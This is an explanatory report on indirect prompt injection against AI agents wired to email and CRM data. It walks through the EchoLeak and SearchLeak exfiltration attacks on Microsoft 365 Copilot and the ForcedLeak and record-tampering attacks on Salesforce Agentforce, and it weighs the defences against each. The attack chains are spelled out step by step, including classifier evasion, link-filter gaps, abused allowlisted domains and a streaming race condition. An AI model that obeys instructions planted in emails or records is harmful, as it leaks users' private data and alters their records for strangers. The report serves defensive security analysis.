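# AI agents on real email and customer records: what early deployments show about defences against prompt injection

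## How text in an email or customer record can redirect an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, updating a record or sending a message. Companies now connect agents to their employees' email and to their customer relationship management (CRM) systems, the databases where they keep leads, customers and deals. Individuals connect agents to their own inboxes. These agents read a lot of text written by strangers, because anyone can send an email, and on many company websites anyone can fill in a form that creates a sales lead.

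In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads for someone else, hoping the agent will do something its user never asked for. Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach other people's systems remotely by leaving text where those systems would retrieve it, using Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and test applications of their own. They also listed email as a route for the attack, and warned that a mail assistant able to read and send messages could spread an injected instruction from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

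### The agent loop

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into three parts. The language model interprets the request and picks the next step, but it has no direct access to the mailbox. A framework, ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, keeps the list of tools and executes the tool calls that the model requests. The mail service stores, searches, sends and deletes the messages. In a CRM agent, the customer database replaces the mail service.

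These parts work in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says every agent has the same loop at its core. The harmless, invented example below follows the loop through a CRM.

An office furniture firm has connected an agent to its customer database. A visitor to the firm's website fills in the contact form in the name of a joinery business, asks about forty desks, and adds in the description field that any assistant summarising the enquiry should call the joinery a top-priority customer. The form creates a lead record, and three days later an employee asks the agent to summarise it.

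1. The framework builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the system prompt, in which the developer has written down the agent's job and its rules, and a description of each tool: here one for reading a record, one for changing a field and one for sending an email. The employee's request comes last.
2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the model generates further tokens in reply.
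3. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The model does not yet have the record, so it requests the tool that reads one, and the framework fetches the lead from the database.
4. The framework appends the record to the prompt, description field included, and queries the model again.
5. The cycle continues until the model produces an answer for the employee instead of another tool call.

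Wu and colleagues represent the information behind each decision as *C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩, where *P* is the system prompt, *I* is the user's instruction, *M*ₜ is the mailbox content available to the model at step *t*, and Ω is the set of tools. In the furniture firm's case, *M*ₜ is empty when the employee makes her request and contains the visitor's sentence one step later. The visitor controls only part of *M*ₜ. He has no password, cannot edit the system prompt and does not know when anyone will ask for a summary. But the model picks its next action based on all four elements, so the same request from the employee can lead to different actions depending on what the record contains.

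The model may mention in its summary that the description includes an odd request. It may follow the instruction and call the joinery a top-priority customer. Or, since it has a tool for changing fields, it may set the lead's priority to the highest value, and the employee will not notice unless she opens the record. The visitor's text is also still in the prompt when the employee turns to her next task because, as Bolin explains, each new request in a conversation goes to the model with the earlier messages and tool results attached.

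All text in a prompt influences the output, but Microsoft (2025) counts an injection as a vulnerability only where it has a security effect, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. An injection that only makes a summary more flattering is little more than a nuisance. Injected text is still a real route for attack. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma attacked Salesforce's Agentforce through the description field of a web form, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

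### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, looks much the same. A carelessly built website takes whatever a visitor types into a search box and pastes it into a command in SQL, the language of databases. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named the newer attack after SQL injection.

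Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot for the name, which fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text arrives. The database then treats that text only as a value to compare with the names on file, and never runs it, even if it contains SQL.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. A database engine processes instructions and data separately, but a language model has only one process, which is to predict the next token from all the tokens so far. The system prompt, the employee's request and the description field are all parts of one sequence. A developer can add a line labelling everything below it as data,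 but that line is only more text in the sequence, and no mechanism enforces it.

Role labels do not separate instructions from data either. OpenAI's interface gives each item of the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have, in the order system, developer, user, assistant. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds rather than by its label.

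David C prefers to compare an agent with a "confused deputy", a highly privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable, so a designer should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The furniture firm would not let a website visitor edit its customer database, so an agent reading the visitor's enquiry should not be able to edit the database either.

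### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

How much damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An inbox gives an agent the first two, since it holds private correspondence and accepts mail from anyone. An email agent that can also send messages has all three, even with no other tools connected.

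A way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent may have one even without a tool for sending email. Microsoft lists several forms of exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. An agent's answer may contain an image whose web address includes the data, so the user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Security researchers call this attack zero-click because it needs no click or mistake from the victim, only normal use of the agent. The answer may instead contain a link for the user to click, or the agent may have a tool that writes to a public place. An attacker who can see whether the agent called a particular tool can also learn one bit of information from that alone.

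Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a rule for designers. Within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

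Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. Without A, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out. A sales or support inbox has to accept mail from strangers, and an agent managing it needs access to real mail, so designers mostly have to restrict what the agent can send or change.

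Willison's conditions concern only data theft, and an agent that is safe from theft can still follow an injected instruction to raise a lead's priority or delete a message. Meta's scheme is broader, because its second property (B) includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third includes changing state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the extension but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe", since this pair can do harm even where no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without it can write only to something like a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

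Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". A customer database surely qualifies. The furniture firm's agent then has all three properties even without its tool for sending email, and under Meta's rule it should not change a record without supervision. Useful agents will often have all three properties. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article from the security company Sophos, says that people want agents that read their data, understand outside context and take action, and he calls the resulting exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness". Meta concedes that the rule suits some tasks badly, such as background processes in which stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also does not address milder results of an injection, such as a false statement in a summary.

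### The defences

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

The probabilistic defences are meant to stop the model from following injected text. *Prompt rules* are instructions in the system prompt not to obey commands found in emails, records or web pages. *Data marking* supports these rules by making untrusted text look different from the rest. Microsoft's version, spotlighting, has three modes: random delimiters around the text, a special character throughout it, or an encoding the model can read, such as base64. An *injection classifier* is a separate model or filter meant to detect injected instructions before the agent acts on them. Microsoft trained its own, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages. In *model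 training*, developers train the agent's model to put genuine instructions ahead of anything in the data that merely looks like one.

An attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways, so David C warns against filters that block known phrases. Willison is harsher about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. The strongest support for his view is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and thirteen co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison reports that the team tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (a user's own attempts to get round a model's restrictions) with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, rose above 90% for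 most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting 28% of the time, and automated adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time. PIGuard, a classifier, did best, but the rate against it still rose from 0% to 71%.

Those attackers could try many times and learn from the results, but someone who emails a company usually cannot see what the agent did with the message. David C notes that an attacker who has to refine an attack may also leave failed tool calls for the company to find. A defence that fails in such a test may therefore still stop many of the attacks a company normally receives, but it is a poor choice as the only defence.

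The other group of defences is designed on the assumption that some injections will get through, and limits what the agent can do afterwards. A *URL allowlist* specifies the only web addresses that an agent's output may link to or send requests to. *Permission scoping* gives an agent only the tools and data that its task needs, and enforces the limit in code rather than in the prompt. An agent that writes summaries for the furniture firm would have no tool for changing fields. Microsoft also advises developers to make privileges short-lived and remove them after each use. Code can also check the details of an action. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent tries to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, and a program blocks the approval because the limit is $50,000, regardless of the agent's reason for proposing it.

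*Isolation* separates the component that reads untrusted text from the component that can act. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, the model that reads the email has no tools, and a second model uses the tools without ever seeing the email's text. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model proposes actions and a separate policy engine decides whether to execute them. McKerchar could not name a mainstream agent framework that had adopted either design.

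An *approval gate* is a step at which a person must confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, can draft a message, but the user has to approve it and press send.

Limits enforced in code can hold even when the model fully follows an injected instruction, but they cover only what the code checks. An allowlist blocks requests to unlisted addresses but does not protect against an altered record. An approval gate asks a person to confirm an action but cannot ensure that they read the request, and McKerchar warns that people who face too many requests approve them by reflex. Tight allowlists also make an agent less useful, because they prevent open-ended research and need a new entry for every integration.

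### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a defence held or failed rest on very different kinds of evidence. The most telling is harm to real users, where an attacker outside any test used an injection and someone lost data or money or had an agent act against them. Such evidence is scarce, and McKerchar notes that the most widely cited cases are research demonstrations and proofs of concept. The
 scarcity is hard to interpret because attackers may seldom try, victims may not notice, or companies may not disclose attacks.

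A researcher's demonstration on a live product proves that an attack could get past the product's defences on a certain date. It doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether anyone else had found it. Willison lists more than a dozen such findings between 2023 and 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. This kind of fix leaves the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

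In a controlled test, testers run many attacks against a known set-up and measure how often they succeed, so it is the only one of the four that allows a fair comparison between defences. The result depends on the attacks the testers chose, as the gap between 28% and 99% for spotlighting shows.

An operator's own account is a report by a company or individual on an agent they run or sell. Operators have logs that no outsider can see, but they also have an interest in the outcome, so an operator's admission that a defence failed deserves more trust than an assurance that it held.

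## Microsoft 365 Copilot: two demonstrated data leaks past its filters

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the emails, files and chats that she has permission to open, adds relevant passages to the prompt, and has a language model write an answer from them. Because Copilot searches her inbox, a stranger's email can end up in the prompt. Microsoft had built several defences against attacks through such emails. In 2025 researchers got private data past them in an attack they named EchoLeak, and in 2026 a different team got data out of Copilot with another attack, SearchLeak.

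### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak. Its researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). The company's technical account is Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). In *EchoLeak* (2025), Reddy and Gujral later analysed the attack as a series of failed defences, but they worked from published material and did not rerun the attack. Microsoft accepted the finding and repaired its product, which is better confirmation of the flaw than their analysis.

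The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. The email takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search selects the email as relevant. Aim's researchers made this more likely by writing a long message covering many workplace topics. Once the email is in the prompt, its instructions tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information it can see. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker also needed a way to get that information to their own server. The attack had to get past three defences.

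The first defence was a classifier meant to stop injection emails before they reached the model. Microsoft calls these attacks XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. Aim's researchers got past the classifier by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Its designers apparently assumed that an injected instruction would look like a command to a machine. But business email is full of instructions, and a request to compile project details can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sent it and whether a person or an AI reads it. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that developers have few good collections of real injections on which to train a classifier.

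The next defence checked Copilot's answer. To prevent exfiltration through links, Copilot removed links to outside websites before the employee could click on them. The filter was ordinary code that did not have to judge anyone's intentions, but it did have to recognise every link. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation with more than one way to write a link, and the filter caught the usual form but missed others. It had the same gap for images, which was worse because images load without a click.

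The last defence was the content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. The website sends this list with the page, and the browser blocks material from any other domain, even if an attacker has misled the model. Copilot's policy stopped the simplest version of the attack, in which the image's address pointed straight to the attacker's server.

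The policy had about thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and at least two of those services would fetch a web address supplied by someone else. Aim's researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy relied on requests to approved domains going no further, which a browser cannot check because it has no access to what a server does with a request.

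The employee would have noticed very little. The email also asked its "recipient" not to mention it, and Copilot left it out of its list of sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the result looked like a broken link or image.

Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim is narrower and easier to defend. He says earlier attacks needed the user to point a chatbot at a malicious document, or could take only certain data, while EchoLeak needed only normal use and could take anything in the model's context.

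The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He thought this very slow, and attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the company's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record in a public catalogue of software flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

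### SearchLeak

A year later the security company Varonis attacked Copilot's enterprise search, which finds emails, meetings and files for employees. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that together let an attacker steal data with one click.

A link to a search page can contain the search terms, so that the page opens with results already showing. Copilot's search page accepted such links, but it passed the text in the link to the model as a prompt, and Copilot carried it out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put a request in a link to a genuine Microsoft address and send it to an employee by any channel. If the employee clicked, Copilot would search her mailbox on the attacker's behalf. Varonis demonstrated this with the title of an email. A title alone can be useful to an attacker, since some services put login codes in the subject line. The attacker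 could also get at calendar entries and any indexed company files that the employee could open.

In the notation of Wu and colleagues, EchoLeak's text arrived as part of *M*ₜ, the mailbox content, whereas SearchLeak's arrived as *I*, the user's own instruction. Microsoft separates attacks in which the user enters a manipulated prompt from attacks in which the instructions come from outside content, such as a shared file. A prompt in a link fits neither description well, because an outsider writes it but the product treats it as the user's request. Data marking would therefore not flag the text as outside content, and a model trained to put the user's instructions first would give it priority. Varonis does not report whether a classifier examined the text in the link.

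The second weakness was timing. Microsoft knew that an answer might contain code that a browser would act on, so a cleaning step wrapped the answer in formatting that makes the browser show code as plain text. But that step ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and Copilot displays its answers as it writes them. A browser requests an image as soon as the code for it arrives, so the request had already gone out before the cleaning took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

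The content security policy still blocked requests to unknown servers, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image service fetches a picture from an address that the user supplies. The injected prompt made Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and gave the attacker's server as the picture's location. When Bing tried to fetch the picture, it sent the stolen text to the attacker's server.

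Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical but scores it at 6.5, well below EchoLeak, partly because the victim has to click a link. That requirement offered little protection, because the link led to a real Microsoft domain and tools that block links to suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it.

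The first step also had a precedent. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Varonis had found before SearchLeak and which also put a prompt inside a link. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis's researchers were surprised that the technique still worked in the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger protection.

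### The layer that failed the same way twice

Copilot's output cleaning failed in both attacks. In 2025 the filter missed some ways of writing a link, and in 2026 the cleaning came too late. The content security policy also failed both times, because it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would contact any server an outsider named.

The entry for Bing's domains that Varonis later used was already in Copilot's image policy in 2025. It appears among the first few lines of the policy as Aim's researchers found it, which Ravia's article reproduces. Whatever Microsoft did about the service in Teams, it evidently did not close the same route through every other domain on the policy's list. The Next Web says each new Copilot disclosure bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. In this layer, though, the EchoLeak fix seems simply to have left a gap open, which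 Varonis then found.

In Microsoft's defence, Bing's search by image is meant to fetch pictures from outside addresses, and nobody reviewing Bing alone would call that a fault. It becomes dangerous only when another product puts Bing on its allowlist and also displays text that an attacker can influence. Microsoft has many services and many teams, and someone would have to examine each combination of services to find such problems.

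Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict policy that denies everything by default, avoids entries covering whole families of addresses, and allows only those of the application's own domains that it needs. This is sound advice, but Teams and Bing both belong to Microsoft, so a rule based on ownership might not have excluded either. Varonis proposes a better test, which treats any listed domain as a possible way out for data if it fetches addresses that users supply. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed media proxy, a single server that handles every image and accepts only addresses carrying a valid, short-lived signature from the application. The server would refuse an address that the model wrote under an attacker's influence, because it would have no signature.

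Reddy and Gujral list in a table which defences should stop each step of an attack like EchoLeak. According to the table, strict policies and signed proxies would stop the zero-click theft, but separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt would not. They label the table theoretical and ran no experiments, yet elsewhere in the paper they refer to results "in our tests". The table is best read as informed opinion.

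Even a perfect image policy would not have stopped Aim's first version of EchoLeak, which used a link that the employee had to click. A content security policy is a good defence against zero-click theft through a web page, but it needs a working link filter alongside it. It also does not restrict an agent's tools, which run outside the browser.

### What Microsoft changed and what it says

Microsoft's catalogue entry for EchoLeak does not describe the repair, but Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft began removing images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* mentions two further controls for customers: tags that stop Copilot from processing external email, and a planned feature to keep it away from emails with sensitivity labels. Both reduce what Copilot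 can do, and both depend on Copilot following the tags and labels. A later section covers a fault in its handling of confidential mail.

These changes suited an attack that arrived by email. They would have done little against SearchLeak, because its instructions came through a link and its image appeared only in Copilot's answer.

Microsoft published an account of its layered defence in July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public. The first layers are prompt rules, spotlighting and Prompt Shields. If an injection gets past them, access controls limit the data it can reach, known exfiltration methods are blocked in code, and the riskiest actions need the user's consent. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection will not harm customers, and does not rely on blocking every one. It compares this with the way operating systems contain memory errors that programmers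 have failed to prevent. Its guidance to developers is to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable.

By that standard, Microsoft had planned for the classifier's failure in EchoLeak. The failures of the link filter and the content security policy are more serious, because these layers were meant to prevent a leak after an injection succeeded. Both were deterministic defences, which Microsoft prefers for their "hard guarantees". Each worked as coded, but the filter recognised only one form of link and the policy checked only the first server a request would reach, so the attackers needed only a case that these rules didn't cover.

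Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through Markdown images, it also blocked some kinds of untrusted link. EchoLeak and SearchLeak cast doubt on that claim, because a search for variants of the Teams problem should have included Bing, a prominent service on the same short list. The July article discusses neither EchoLeak nor the risk of approved domains that forward requests. It describes research on stronger designs, including FIDES, a system that tries to block injections by controlling how information flows through an agent, and LLMail-Inject, a public attack contest that a later section covers.

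Microsoft's statements about harm to customers are reassuring but brief. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported EchoLeak in time for Microsoft to deal with it "before our customers were impacted". Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none", according to the GCVE record. In its SearchLeak advisory, Microsoft answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and The Next Web reports that the company has no evidence of malicious use.

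Microsoft was well placed to check for victims, since both attacks sent the stolen data through its own servers. Neither its statement to Goldman nor its SearchLeak advisory explained what it had searched for or how far back. Any victims could hardly have noticed the theft, and Ravia thinks it very likely that organisations using Copilot were at risk until the fix. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that both attacks worked on a live product, but the claim that there are no known victims rests mostly on Microsoft's word.

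Outsiders can also learn little from Microsoft's advisories. The one for SearchLeak describes the flaw in a single sentence as a form of command injection, and mentions neither Bing nor the timing of the cleaning step. The resemblance to EchoLeak is visible only in Varonis's report. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published three more critical flaws in its Copilot products, all of which could disclose information, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*. In August, after SearchLeak, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that let prompts run without the user's consent, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence on the details.

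### Why several layers can fail together

Part of the case for using several filters is that an attack must get past all of them. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The calculation fails if the filters make the same mistake. An attacker who finds a message that exploits a shared assumption gets past all of them every time, and attackers look for such messages.

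The defences in these cases shared an assumption that Microsoft's domains are safe. In SearchLeak, a filter for suspicious links would pass the attacker's link because it led to Microsoft, and the browser would pass the image because it came from Bing. Different software makes these two checks at different times, but both depend only on who owns an address, not on what the service there will do with a request. Something similar may have been true of EchoLeak. Ravia says the link filter was supposed to let internal pages through, so even a filter that recognised every form of link might have accepted the address in Teams, though he does not report testing this. Salesforce's Agentforce, covered in the next section, also had an allowlist that attackers got around.

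Defences can also fail together because of the order in which they run. Microsoft's cleaning step was effective only if nothing acted on an answer before it was complete, but the browser acted on each piece as it arrived. When the request left, the content security policy was therefore the only one of the two layers in force. Human review can fail in the same way, because an employee who notices something odd in a finished answer is too late if the browser has already loaded the image. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of output before the browser displays it, which would put the two layers back in the right order.

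Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot's defences each failed "under modest adversarial pressure", which seems harsh for an attack that took a specialist team about three months to prepare. The layers made Copilot harder to attack, since Aim had to defeat a classifier, a link filter and a browser policy before it could steal data without the user clicking anything. But the same email could then have worked against many companies, because they all used the same service and, as far as Ravia knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack.

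Layers of defence are more likely to fail separately if they depend on different facts. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources alone by default and use external email only when the user asks for it. EchoLeak would then fail even with a faulty link filter, because the attacker's message would not be in the prompt when the employee asked about an internal project. This rule would not stop SearchLeak, because the attacker's text was submitted as the employee's request and the data was internal. For that attack, the search page could show the text from the link and wait for the employee to press a key before running it. She might press the key without reading the text, but the attack would then need a human mistake as well as three software faults.

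## Salesforce Agentforce: a web form, an allowlist and its bypass

Salesforce sells a CRM system, and its Agentforce platform lets customers build agents that read and change CRM records. In 2025 and 2026, three security companies reported that a stranger could redirect such an agent by filling in a form on a company's website. After the first report, Salesforce began enforcing an allowlist for URLs in its agents' output. Researchers then attacked the same product through the same form, which makes it easier to see what an allowlist changes.

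### A public form that writes to the customer database

The form is part of Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which works like the furniture firm's contact form in the first section's invented example. The visitor needs no account, and no employee has to look at the text before it enters the database.

The free-text description is often the most useful part of a lead, because the visitor explains there what he wants to buy. An agent that ranks, summarises or answers leads has to read it, so the designer's main remaining option is to restrict what the agent may change or send, as with a sales inbox under Meta's Rule of Two.

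A form also suits an attacker better than an email in some ways. The attacker in EchoLeak had to write a message that Copilot's search would select, whereas an employee who asks Agentforce about a new lead sends the agent straight to the attacker's text. The text then stays in the database, and Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that every further request about the lead gives the injected instruction another chance to work. Language models don't always respond the same way, so an agent that ignores the instruction once may follow it later.

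### ForcedLeak

The security company Noma reported the first of these flaws to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak, according to The Hacker News (2025). ForcedLeak affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The flaw's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

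Noma's attack started with the description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 English words. That is far more than a sales enquiry needs, and it leaves room for several instructions surrounded by plenty of harmless text. A shorter limit would make an attack harder, but a single sentence can be enough for an injection.

The agent also answered questions unrelated to its sales role. When Noma's researchers tested for this, it answered a simple question about mixing colours (Dataconomy, 2025). Varonis, which also analysed the flaw, attributes it partly to missing boundaries between the different kinds of text in the agent's context.

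A stricter limit on topics would have stopped the colour question, but probably not the theft. Noma's text also contained a request for the email addresses of the company's leads, and looking up leads is what a sales agent is for. The request was harmful because of who made it and where the answer would go, and a rule that limits the agent to sales topics checks neither.

To get the addresses out, Noma used an image whose URL contained them, the same method as in EchoLeak. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but the registration of one approved domain had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain. Noma's researchers bought it for five dollars, according to updategamers' *Prompt injection* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register. The policy still listed the domain as trusted, so the browser sent the image request, including the data, to their server.

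Microsoft's policy failed because approved services passed requests on to other servers. Salesforce's allowlist still included a domain that had changed owners. Approving a domain means trusting whoever controls it, but the browser doesn't check whether that owner has changed. Other defences could have failed too, since Varonis notes that data sent to an approved domain could leave without setting off alerts about outbound traffic.

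ForcedLeak used a known method. Willison's short post *ForcedLeak* classed it as a classic case of his lethal trifecta, with an image used to send the data out. Zenity, a security company whose own attacks on Salesforce are described below, traced the image method to Johann Rehberger's demonstration against a Bing agent in June 2023, more than two years earlier. It also pointed to a 2024 talk in which its co-founder Michael Bargury got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data. Zenity sells protection for agents and so has a reason to stress that such attacks recur, but the dates support it. Salesforce had clearly anticipated the method, because it restricted images, but it failed to maintain the restriction.

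Dataconomy reports a comparison between this attack and cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone saves code on a website and it later runs in other visitors' browsers. In both attacks, a stranger stores text and later gains the powers of whoever opens it. But cross-site scripting, like SQL injection, has a remedy that prompt injection lacks.

### How Salesforce enforced its list

Salesforce bought back the expired domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs feature for Agentforce on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma reported the vulnerability. Noma published its findings later that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also describes these two measures as the fix.

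Trusted URLs is a list of the domains that an organisation considers safe. After the model has written an answer, software compares each web address in it with the list and removes any address whose domain is missing before the answer reaches the user. Suppose an instruction in a lead's description makes the furniture firm's agent end its summary with an image from the visitor's server. Even though the agent has obeyed the instruction, the employee's browser never receives the image's address, so it doesn't send a request to that server.

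Redaction can remove an ordinary link, which a content security policy would let the employee click. It can also protect an answer that appears outside a web page, such as in the chat service Slack, where a Salesforce page's policy has no effect.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". The spokesperson did not say in that statement that the agents would stop following instructions in leads. The Hacker News reports that Salesforce called the enforced list a "defense-in-depth" control, a term for a layer that should limit the damage if another fails.

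Salesforce Ben also relayed advice that customers should validate the text visitors enter, look for injections in every field outsiders can fill in, and clean data from untrusted sources. A program can easily validate a telephone number by rejecting anything that isn't a digit. No such rule exists for a long description in ordinary prose, so the advice amounts to installing an injection classifier, with the weaknesses described in the first section.

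Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. An attacker could extract data by this route only while holding the expired domain, which was still for sale when Noma's researchers found it, so nobody was collecting data through it then. But someone may have owned it earlier or found another way to get data out. Customers may find it easier to look for attempts than victims of an email attack would, because the injected text stays in the lead record until someone deletes it.

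### Changed records and sent messages

An attacker can harm a company without making its agent display a link. Bargury demonstrated this in 2025 with Salesforce Einstein, a set of AI features that can update contact details automatically and connect to Slack. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how the attacker plants records in the CRM that look like harmless customer cases but contain instructions for the agent. When a sales representative asks a routine question, such as what her latest cases are, the agent reads the planted records along with the real ones and follows the instructions.

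In Bargury's demonstration, the instructions made the agent change customers' contact details so that messages to those customers would go through the attacker's domain. The company's own mail system would then send its quotes, invoices and replies to the attacker. The agent's answer need not contain a web address, so Trusted URLs would have nothing to redact, and the changed email address would look like ordinary customer data.

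The theft is also slower and harder to trace than ForcedLeak, where the image leaks data once, when the browser loads it. A changed address keeps leaking data until someone corrects it. The employee whose question triggered the change might never open the altered records, and colleagues who did would have little reason to doubt an address in the company's own database.

If the agent that lists cases has no tool for editing contacts, it cannot carry out the instruction, however well the attacker words it. If it needs that tool, an approval gate could show the employee the old and new addresses before the change takes effect. A program could also hold back unusual changes, such as switching many customers' addresses to the same unfamiliar domain.

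Bargury's demonstration shows that the change was possible, but it gives no success rate, and Zenity chose both the target and the question. Zenity presented wider findings at the Black Hat USA security conference. According to Morgan, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, it named Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce among the companies at risk, and warned that attackers could keep long-term access by planting instructions in an agent's memory.

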